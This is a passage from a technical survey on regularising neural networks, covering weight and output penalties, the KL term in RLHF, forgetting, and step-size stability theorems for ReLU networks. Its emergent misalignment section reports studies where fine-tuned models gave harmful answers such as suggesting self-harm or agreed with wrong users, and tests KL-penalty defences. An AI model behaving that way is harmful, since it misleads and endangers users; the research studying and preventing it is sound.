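Distance in weights can be completely different from distance in outputs. The first section gave two settings of a ReLU neuron, with outgoing weights a = 1 and a = 0.1, that compute the same function but are about 163 apart in squared distance. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.2 in the second setting doubles the neuron's output everywhere, but moves the weights a squared distance of only 0.01. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) raises this objection to L²-SP and reports that ordinary weight decay was very competitive with it on pictures of birds, cars, aircraft and flowers.

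One remedy is to weight each squared change by the importance of that weight:

λ Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F, which the natural gradient method also uses. The KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after a small weight change Δθ is about ½·ΔθᵀFΔθ, so the weighted distance roughly approximates the distance in outputs.

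The diagonal Fisher penalty only roughly approximates the KL divergence between the new and old outputs, for two reasons. First, the formula is accurate only for small changes. For example, a model that chooses between two words might have a single weight z and give the first word a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If that probability moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the formula gives 0.053, but the true divergence is 0.037. If it moves from 0.8 to 0.99, the formula gives 0.82, but the true divergence is 0.18. Second, the diagonal ignores how changes in different weights can cancel. For the neuron a·ReLU(wx + b) with a = 1, w = 1 and b = −1, the derivatives of the output at x = 2 with respect to a, w and b are 1, 2 and 1. A slight rescaling changes the three weights in the proportions −1, 1 and −1, so the output changes by −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The diagonal penalty adds the squares, 1 + 4 + 1, and so penalises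 a change that has no effect on the function.

Fisher weighting did not improve accuracy on the new task in the 2018 tests. Plain L²-SP scored 84.2%, 85.1%, 83.5% and 86.4% in four comparisons, and the Fisher-weighted version scored 84.0%, 85.1%, 83.3% and 86.0%.

### Learning tasks in sequence

Researchers developed importance weighting to prevent forgetting. In *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, a network learns task A, then learns task B without access to A's data. *Uncertainty modeling for fine-tuned implicit functions* (2024) describes how the penalty above keeps the weights near their values after task A while the network learns B. In Bayesian terms, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior after A becomes the prior for B. From task A, the method needs to keep only the old weights and one importance value for each.

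Function-space methods instead store some inputs from task A and penalise changes in the network's outputs on them. According to *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), Benjamin and colleagues showed that even a small set of stored examples worked well. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) justifies penalising outputs on the grounds that different weights can produce the same outputs. It acknowledges, however, that the exact method would require storing all past data, and that earlier practical versions didn't consistently beat penalties on the weights.

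How best to choose the stored inputs, or anchor points, is still largely an open question, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). In 1995 Robins found that random patterns could work reasonably well for simple tasks.

### The KL term in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward r, and the language model then trains to produce answers with a high reward. The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, is to maximise

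E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, x a prompt and y an answer. If π could take any form, the best answer distribution would be π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. With starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, the second answer ends up with a probability of 0.40 when β = 1 and 0.9998 when β = 0.1.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives several reasons for the KL term. The term keeps some randomness in the answers and keeps the model within the range where the learned reward is valid. In one task, people judged only the style of a text, and the KL term kept the text coherent and on topic.

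Developers can't sum the divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates. In the two-word example, the log ratio is 0.118 for the first word and −0.693 for the second, and it averages 0.037 over generated words. A common alternative is q/p − 1 − log(q/p), which gives 0.007 and 0.307. It has the same average but varies less.

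*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each text and which texts the model generates. Adding the log ratio directly to the loss accounts only for the change in the log ratio, which averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds only noise. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way, training became unstable at several values of β. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and the resulting models did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

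Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL term when training models to produce long chains of reasoning. *DAPO* (2025) drops it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The reward comes from checking the final answer, so the term isn't needed to stop the model from exploiting a learned reward model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the term for stability but periodically replaces π₀ with a recent copy of the model, after finding that the term can come to dominate the loss. With these resets, the penalty limits how quickly the outputs change, much as Hilbert-constrained gradient descent does, and no longer ties the model to its original behaviour.

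### Which distance goes with forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared weight distance and output distance as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone in many different ways. A quadratic function of the forward KL, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The Fisher-weighted distance in weights explained 58%, and the sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%. In language models, the KL explained 71%.

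None of this involved a KL penalty, so most of the evidence is correlational. But Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the digit network's outputs least, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. The pattern may not hold generally. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement on two language models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Higher KL was associated with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six runs.

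Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They trained on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks and computed the KL penalty on those same examples. The table gives average changes in points on two different scales.

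| KL strength β | Loss on general tests | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Without the penalty, the largest model's general score fell from 68.3 to about 47.4, below the smallest model's score before fine-tuning. The weakest penalty nearly halved the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. Riemer and colleagues did not test a penalty on the weights.

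Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same task in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs, then measured translation quality, general ability, and whether the model still followed instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length.

| Training | Translation quality | General ability | Translation instructions |
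|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| No penalty | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Selective decay towards the starting weights | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |

Both weight penalties did better than the KL penalty here, but the comparison is uneven. Scholz and colleagues computed EWC's importance values from 10,000 examples of general instructions, whereas the KL penalty covered only the translation data. When they computed the values from 1,600 translation instructions instead, EWC's general score dropped to 58.1, almost the same as with the KL penalty. Much of EWC's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra data. They didn't try the KL penalty on the general instructions, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the distance measure.

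It is also unclear why a KL penalty on the training data prevented nearly all forgetting for Riemer and colleagues but so little here. The two experiments differ in the amount of data (a thousand times more for translation), the strength of the penalty and the use of LoRA.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by suggesting self-harm. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need to prevent it while still allowing the customer's task to succeed.

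Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly bad answers in each of four areas: code, law, medicine and security. They added a KL penalty with strength λ, computed on the same training data, and had another language model judge the fine-tuned models' answers. These were the results for bad medical advice.

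| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The medical column measures how well the model learned what the data taught, so higher is better. At λ = 0.1, the penalty cut misalignment on general questions by 90% to 92% in all four areas, but the model kept only 38% to 69% of the narrow behaviour. A 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar trade-off.

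The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks depended on how far the task departed from what the model already did. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The starting model strongly predicts answers based on the usual meanings, so every correct answer incurs a large penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the starting model couldn't answer at all, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty, and to 87.7% with a KL penalty of strength 0.1.

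Most of these figures come from single runs. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found, on Qwen 2.5 models of the same two sizes, that the standard test gives substantially different rates when its prompts are longer. The percentages may therefore differ on other questions.

Kaczér and colleagues also penalised changes in the model's internal activations, but misalignment stayed at about its original level at every strength they tried. They didn't test a penalty on the weights, but there is reason to expect it to do badly. They report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change in its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one area. If so, a penalty on plain weight distance would favour the broad misalignment it was meant to prevent.

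### Only the chosen inputs count

Like a sampled slope penalty, a KL penalty constrains the model only on the inputs where it is computed. If those inputs are the fine-tuning data, it also penalises change where the model is supposed to change. Scholz and colleagues explain their weak KL result by saying that the penalty hindered learning on translation prompts and left the model's behaviour on every other prompt unconstrained.

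One can instead compute the penalty on other inputs, and Kaczér and colleagues came close to doing so with a method they regard as adding data. They took general prompts, had the original model answer them, and mixed the answers into the training set. For answers y drawn at random from the original model π₀,

E[−log π(y|x)] = KL(π₀ ‖ π) + constant

so ordinary training on these answers amounts to a forward KL penalty on the general prompts. With half as much of this data again as there was training data, misalignment on general questions fell to between 0.4% and 0.6% in all four areas, and the model learned the narrow behaviour fully. The drawback was that 11% to 15% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty on the training data.

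In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice with a KL penalty computed on about 300 examples of good behaviour. The penalty was one of the two best of the seven methods they compared. Adding the same examples to the training data instead slightly reduced the model's alignment on general questions.

How far the protection extends depends on the corrective examples. Azarbal and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors, using data in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became more likely to agree with users who were wrong about mathematics, capital cities or medicine. Of the kinds of corrective example they tried, only those about greatest common divisors prevented this on questions about greatest common divisors. Results varied widely between training runs.

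The penalty also works only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that, in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread beyond its original area.

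## Proofs that a large step size limits how sharply the function bends

Most of the penalties in the previous sections are terms added to training. The step size η of gradient descent also restricts the functions that training can return, even without a penalty. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the loss, as a function of the weights, curves too strongly for the step size. For networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have proved that this also limits how sharply the network's function bends.

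### Why gradient descent can't stay at a sharp minimum

The loss L(θ) = ½sθ² has a single weight θ, curvature s and its minimum at θ = 0. Its gradient is sθ, so each step of GD with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs. Suppose s = 10. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0, and GD reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.15 the factor is −0.5, so GD overshoots but halves its distance to the minimum each time. With η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots to a point 10% further away, and after 50 steps GD is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started. GD stays close to the minimum only if s ≤ 2/η.

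With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix H, the *Hessian*. Near a minimum θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), so

θₜ₊₁ − θ* ≈ (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ*)

Along each eigenvector of the Hessian H, a GD step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the minimum's *sharpness*. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, any small displacement along the corresponding eigenvector grows with each step, and GD moves away from the minimum. A minimum is *stable* for step size η if its sharpness is at most 2/η.

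GD with too large a step size η diverges on a purely quadratic loss, but not necessarily on a neural network's loss. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* describes how Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch GD in 2021 and saw the sharpness rise steadily to 2/η and then hover there, while the loss kept falling unevenly over long periods. They called this regime the *edge of stability*. According to the usual explanation, summarised in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the weights start jumping back and forth along the sharpest direction once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and these jumps cause a slow drift towards flatter regions.

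 The threshold therefore matters in practice, because halving the step size lets the sharpness climb about twice as high.

*The Road Taken* (2026) trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with GD, Adam, AdaGrad and two filtered versions of GD, and found systematic deviations from the usual formula for the sharpness threshold. For SGD, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sharpness depends on batch size as well as step size.

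### From flat weights to limited bending

In 2021, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, translated the condition on sharpness into a condition on the function. They studied networks with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

trained on n examples with the loss (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)². This is half the average squared error from the first section, and without the factor of ½ all the step sizes below would be half as large. The Hessian is

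H = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ + (1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)·∇²f(xⱼ)

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. If the network fits every example exactly, the second sum is zero. The sharpness then depends only on how strongly small changes in the weights move the outputs at the training inputs.

Different weights that compute the same function can have very different sharpness. For example, f(x) = |x| fits the training inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels 2, 1, 1 and 2. If the network computes f as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the sharpness is 3.9. If it computes f as 0.1·max(0, 10x) + 0.1·max(0, −10x), the sharpness is 126. With a step size of η = 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20, so GD can stay at the first setting of the weights but not at the second. Mulayoff and colleagues count a function as stable if at least one setting that computes it is a stable minimum. To show that a function is unstable,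 they need a lower bound on the sharpness that holds for every setting that computes it.

The proof of the bound has three steps. First, the sharpness at an exact fit is at least the squared length of the average gradient, (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ). The derivative of f with respect to the constant c is 1 at every input, so c contributes 1 to this squared length.

Second, consider a neuron with positive w and a kink at t. Let p be the share of training inputs to the right of t, and m the mean of those inputs. The neuron is active only on them, so the averages of its derivatives with respect to a, w and b are wp(m − t), apm and ap. Their squares add up to

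p²·[w²(m − t)² + a²(1 + m²)] ≥ 2·|a|w · p²(m − t)√(1 + m²)

The same inequality, u² + v² ≥ 2uv, turned weight decay into the path norm. The factor |a|w is the size of the neuron's bend, and the rest depends only on the data and the kink's position t. A neuron with negative w gives the same expression for the inputs to the left of t.

Third, add up the neurons, using the smaller of the two expressions at each kink:

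sharpness ≥ 1 + 2∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx

where g(x) is the smaller of

g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

g⁻(x) = P(X < x)² · E[x − X | X < x] · √(1 + E[X | X < x]²)

and X is a training input picked at random. Each expression multiplies the squared share of inputs on one side of x by their average distance from x, and by a factor that grows as their mean moves away from zero. The weight g is usually largest near the middle of the data, falls towards the outermost inputs, and is zero beyond them.

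A stable minimum has a sharpness of at most 2/η, so a stable function that fits the data must satisfy

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The larger the step, the less the function can bend within the range of the data. The left side can't be negative, so no function that fits the data exactly is stable for η above 2. The result holds for any starting weights and any number of neurons. It also holds for SGD, whose average step equals the GD step, but for SGD a sharpness below 2/η doesn't guarantee stability.

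The left side resembles ∫|f″|, the representation cost from weight decay. But weight decay is meant to find the function with the lowest cost, while the step size only sets an upper limit. The theorem doesn't predict which function below that limit GD reaches, or whether it reaches one at all.

The theorem also assumes that no kink falls on a training input, because the loss has no second derivative there. This excludes many of the smoothest functions that fit the data, since they often have kinks at the data points. Mulayoff and colleagues prove a second version that allows such kinks but adds a term to the right-hand side. The term depends on the number of neurons beyond those the function needs, divided by n. It is small only when there are few spare neurons per example, so this version gives little information about very wide networks.

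### Four training points

For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, half lie to the right of 0, and their mean is 1.5. This gives g(0) = 0.25 × 1.5 × √3.25 ≈ 0.676, and the left side gives the same value. Only the input 2 lies to the right of 1.5, so g(1.5) = 0.0625 × 0.5 × √5 ≈ 0.070. A bend of a given size therefore counts about a tenth as much at 1.5 as at 0.

The slope of |x| changes only at x = 0, where it increases by 2, so ∫|f″|g ≈ 1.35. The function can be stable only if 1/η − ½ is at least 1.35, so the step size η can be at most about 0.54. For |x|, this bound is nearly exact, because the network that computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is stable for step sizes up to 0.51. The table compares |x| with other functions that fit the same four points.

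| Function | Total bending ∫\|f″\| | Weighted bending ∫\|f″\|g | Largest step size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep V that drops to −2 at x = 0 and bends back at ±1.2 | 11 | 4.62 | 0.20 |
| \|x\| | 2 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| max(0.5, \|x\|) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| max(0.9, \|x\|) | 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

The last three functions have the same total bending and the same representation cost, so weight decay doesn't favour any of them, but the step size does. With η = 0.6, GD can't stay at |x| but may stay at a version with a flat bottom, whose bends lie further from the centre. If the true relation is |x|, the larger step rules out the correct function.

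The limit does not restrict the function outside the range of the data. If the data lie between −2 and 2, a network that equals |x| there and turns steeply downwards at x = 3 has the same weighted bending as |x|.

### What happened when researchers changed the step size

Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network of this kind with GD from the same starting weights with several step sizes. With a very small step, GD found a function that bent sharply in places but little where g was large. A medium step gave a much smoother function, especially in the middle of the data. A large step gave a function that was flat in the middle but still bent considerably outside the range of the data, where the theorem sets no limit.

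The sharpness of the solutions matched 2/η, so GD had ended at the edge of stability. The lower bound computed from the function was fairly close to the lowest sharpness at which the network could represent that function. At large step sizes, the bound was also close to the sharpness GD had reached. The bound therefore limited the function in practice, at least in this small network.

In a second experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues isolated the effect of the step size more cleanly. They started two GD runs from the same weights with the same step size, then tripled the step size in one run when GD had nearly reached a minimum. The loss in that run jumped and fell again, and GD settled at a different minimum with a smoother function. The two runs were identical until the step size changed, so the starting weights can't explain the difference.

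### Several inputs

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the result to several inputs. They scale each neuron so that its incoming weights form a vector v of length 1. Its outgoing weight a then gives the size of the crease, and t gives the crease's distance from the origin. Stable solutions that fit the data satisfy

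Σᵢ |aᵢ|·g(vᵢ, tᵢ) ≤ 1/η − ½

where g(v, t) is the smaller of two values, one for each side of the crease. For the side where X·v > t, the value is

P(X·v > t)² · E[X·v − t | X·v > t] · √(1 + ‖E[X | X·v > t]‖²)

If g were 1 everywhere, the left side would be the representation cost that Ongie and colleagues derived with the Radon transform. As with one input, creases through the middle of the data count most, and a crease that separates only a few points from the rest counts for very little. This matters when there are many inputs, and *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) shows how badly the guarantee then weakens.

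Weight decay on one hidden layer can't represent the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) at finite cost. Nacson and colleagues prove that the pyramid's weighted cost is also infinite if the training points surround it, so for any fixed step size, stable solutions with one hidden layer can't come arbitrarily close to it. In their tests with two hidden layers, GD converged to the pyramid itself when the step size was suitable. The functions that a large step favours therefore depend on the architecture.

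Nacson and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a function fits the data and has a low enough representation cost, a low enough weighted cost (with a slightly different weighting) and a gentle slope somewhere, then some setting of the weights makes it a stable minimum for GD. So GD can stay at a function with a low weight-decay penalty if the step size is small enough. The condition is much stricter than necessary. For |x| through the four points, it guarantees stability only for step sizes up to about 0.05, although one setting of the weights is stable up to 0.51.

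In their first experiment, a network with 40 hidden neurons learned to fit random labels almost perfectly on 100 random inputs with 20 coordinates each. Larger steps gave flatter minima and a lower weighted cost. This supports the link between step size and bending, but because the labels were noise, it can't show that less bending improves predictions. In the second experiment, a network with 200 neurons learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones from 512 images, using SGD with batches of 16. Larger steps again lowered the weighted cost, and accuracy on 4,000 other images of each digit rose. That is a correlation on an easy task, and the step size may have improved accuracy in other ways too.

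These theorems cover only one hidden layer. For deeper networks, related stability arguments limit the function's slope instead of its bending.

### Noisy labels

All of the results so far assume that the network fits every label exactly. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed this assumption for networks with one input. When the fit isn't exact, the second sum in the Hessian is no longer zero. They show that it can't offset the first sum by more than an amount that depends on the remaining loss L:

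∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + M·√(2L)

where M is the size of the largest input, or 1 if that is larger. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is 0.125, which corresponds to an average squared error of 0.25. The limit is then 2.5 for η = 0.4 and 100 for η = 0.01.

With noisy labels, GD can't reach an exact fit unless its steps are tiny. If n equally spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise with standard deviation σ, neighbouring labels differ by roughly σ over a gap of order 1/n, so a function through all of them has slopes of order σn. Its slope changes by a similar amount at most of the n points, so its total bending is of order σn². Qiao and colleagues prove that the weighted bending grows at this rate too, so GD can stay at such a function only if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Going from 100 to 1,000 examples lowers the limit on the step size about a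 hundredfold, and adding neurons doesn't raise it.

This guarantees that, in the interior of the data, the gap between training error and expected error on new data shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Under further conditions, the average squared distance from the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), almost the best rate any method can achieve for functions with bounded total bending. Kernel methods, including very wide networks whose weights barely move in training, can't do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. Ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 6.3 at the n^(−4/5) rate and by 4.6 at the n^(−2/3) rate.

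The faster rate comes with several conditions:

- It applies only where g is not too small. For inputs spread evenly over an interval, that can be the middle two thirds.
- The trained network must fit the noisy training labels at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues don't prove that GD achieves this, but it did in their experiments.
- The weights must stay bounded, and the total bending of the true function must be within a limit that shrinks as η grows.

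The last condition means that a larger step isn't always better. Qiao and colleagues illustrate this with 30 equally spaced inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The true function was a tent with slopes of 2 and −2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a simple function with few kinks when η was 0.4, and began to fit the noise when η was 0.01. The error was lowest at intermediate step sizes, as it is at intermediate strengths of an ordinary penalty. The step size was therefore a regulariser in the strict sense of the first section, because it traded some fit for a simpler function.

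The tent itself has a weighted bending of only about 0.27, so the bound for exact fits excludes it only when η exceeds 1.3. This explains why a step of 0.4 could remove most of the noise without necessarily removing the tent's peak. At large step sizes, GD moved most of the kinks outside the range of the data, where they have no effect on the training examples.

### Small steps and added noise

The step size matters much less when it is very small and the network is very wide. Jin and Montúfar's *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* covers this case for networks with one hidden layer. With N hidden neurons, one input and a small enough step, full-batch GD ends within about 1/√N of the function h that fits the data and minimises

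∫ (1/ζ(x)) · (h″(x) − f₀″(x))² dx

after a straight-line adjustment to the labels. Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and ζ depends only on the distribution of the starting weights.

This differs from the stability bound in three ways. First, it identifies the function that GD reaches, instead of ruling some functions out. Second, it penalises the square of the second derivative. If the starting weights and biases are uniformly distributed over suitable ranges, ζ is constant and the change from f₀ is a classical cubic spline. Third, the starting weights determine where bending is penalised least. If they are standard normal, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the penalty on the same amount of bending is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. For training inputs centred on zero, the stability bound instead restricts bending most in the middle.

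Stopping early adds a further penalty. After t steps of size η, the function approximately minimises the squared error on the data plus the integral above times a strength proportional to 1/(ηt), so training for twice as long halves the strength. In this setting, early stopping is therefore close to an explicit function-space penalty on the change from the initial function.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study SGD with weight decay and a little random noise added to the weights at each step. They take the network's width to infinity, the step size to zero and finally the noise to zero. In this limit, the learned function consists of flat pieces separated by at most 2P − 1 hyperplanes, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the one that puts all the inputs in the same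 group. For four points on a line, P is 4, so there are at most seven kinks. For ten points in the plane with no three on a line, P is 46, so there are at most 91 creases.

Liang and colleagues call this *effective width collapse*. Under an extra assumption about how the weights converge, the incoming weights and biases of infinitely many neurons line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, so a finite network could compute the same function. The bound is the same for any positive weight decay. It limits the number of creases but not their size, so it doesn't guarantee that the function is smooth in the sense of S₂.

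In an example from earlier work by Shevchenko and colleagues, a constant function fits the training points (−10, 2) and (10, 2), but the function that noisy SGD selects must have at least one kink between them. This happens because the network has no free constant term and weight decay also applies to its biases. A neuron with constant output 2 needs an outgoing weight and a bias whose product is 2. Two neurons that face in opposite directions, with kinks at −0.1 and 0.1, fit both labels with about a fifth of the weight decay penalty. Their combined output falls to about 0.04 at x = 0.

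### Sampling the weights during training

Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (November 2026) suggest in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* that another source of noise lowers the ceiling on sharpness. They train a normal distribution over weights, as in variational inference, but leave out the divergence from a prior. At each step they draw M settings of the weights from the distribution and average the gradients. People usually regard a small M as a compromise to save computation.

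For linear regression and for losses with bounded curvature, Marusic and colleagues prove that sampling reduces the step size at which the average loss is certain to fall. They then predict that in neural networks the sharpness at the mean weights levels off near

(2/η) / (1 + 1/(Mγ))

where γ is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the gradient from a single sample. If γ = 1, the ceiling is half the usual one for M = 1 and 94% of it for M = 16. With η = 0.05, and if the mean weights fit the data exactly, Mulayoff and colleagues' theorem would then limit the weighted bending to 9.5 for M = 1 and about 18.3 for M = 16.

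Marusic and colleagues tested the prediction on pretrained ResNet34 image classifiers, with M between 1 and 16. Fewer samples led to lower peak sharpness and higher accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted test images. The sharpness followed the predicted curve, but they chose γ to fit the measurements. They also trained with momentum and small batches, which the theorems don't cover, and didn't measure how smooth the classifiers' functions were.

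The link to bending is weaker still for the classifiers because they used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. As the weights grow under this loss, the sharpness eventually falls towards zero, so the condition on 2/η no longer restricts the function in the same way at the end of training. Theory for large steps with such losses covers mostly very simple cases. For example, *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU neurons and one input.

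Marusic and colleagues measured bending directly only in a toy example, a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and three training points. They trained it for 20,000 steps with η = 0.05, using the full data set at each step so that sampling the weights was the only source of noise. The weighted bending ∫|f″|g of the learned functions increased with M.

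## Limits of that guarantee in high dimensions and at the edge of the data

The stability condition restricts bending only where the weight g is large, and g falls to zero at the edge of the data. This gap seems small with one input, because few examples lie near the two ends, but with many inputs most of the data can lie near the edge. Tongtong Liang, Dan Qiao, Yu-Xiang Wang and Rahul Parhi studied how much of the guarantee remains in that case in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025).

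### Neural shattering

For several inputs, Nacson and colleagues' limit on the path norm weighted by g required an exact fit. Liang, Qiao, Wang and Parhi drop that requirement. With each neuron again written as a·max(0, v·x − t), where v has length 1, every stable solution satisfies

Σᵢ |aᵢ|·g(vᵢ, tᵢ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)·√(2L)

where R is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs and L is the remaining training loss. A neuron fires, meaning that its output isn't zero, only on inputs beyond its threshold, which lies at distance |t| from the origin.

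If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions, g shrinks like (1 − |t|)^(d+2) as the threshold t approaches the surface. A threshold at a small distance h = 1 − |t| from the surface cuts off a cap of height h whose base has a radius of about √(2h). The cap's share of the ball's volume is proportional to h·h^((d−1)/2), or h^((d+1)/2). The weight g contains the square of this share, which gives h^(d+1), and the average distance of the cap's points from the threshold contributes another factor of h.

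A neuron with its threshold halfway to the surface fires on 25% of the inputs when d = 1, 10% when d = 5 and 0.8% when d = 20. The data also lie closer to the surface as d grows, with the share of the ball's volume more than 0.9 from the centre rising from 10% for d = 1 to 41% for d = 5 and 88% for d = 20.

A neuron can therefore satisfy the stability condition with a small weight, or with a large weight and a threshold so far out that the neuron fires on very few examples. Liang, Qiao, Wang and Parhi call the second outcome *neural shattering*, because the thresholds break the data into small pieces.

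Suppose a neuron fires on only one of n examples, and that example lies at distance 1 from the origin and δ beyond the neuron's threshold. Then g is at most √2·δ/n². The neuron needs a = 1/δ to raise the output at that example by 1, so it adds at most √2/n² to the quantity that the step size limits. For 512 examples, one such neuron each adds at most about 0.003 in total, while a step size of 0.9 allows 0.61 even for an exact fit. The step size therefore hardly stops a network from memorising labels if the network can isolate its examples. With one input, a single neuron can isolate only the outermost examples, and fitting the others takes kinks in the middle of the data, where g is large.

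### How fast the guarantee weakens

The proof bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data, by splitting the ball into an outer shell of thickness ε and the interior. In the shell, it assumes the worst possible error. In the interior, g is at least about ε^(d+2) for every neuron that bends the function there, so these neurons' ordinary path norm is at most the stability limit divided by ε^(d+2). Known results for networks with a bounded path norm then apply. A thicker shell means assuming the worst error for more examples, but it also tightens the bound on the path norm. Choosing ε to balance these two effects gives an upper bound on the gap of about n^(−1/(2d+2)), leaving out logarithmic factors.

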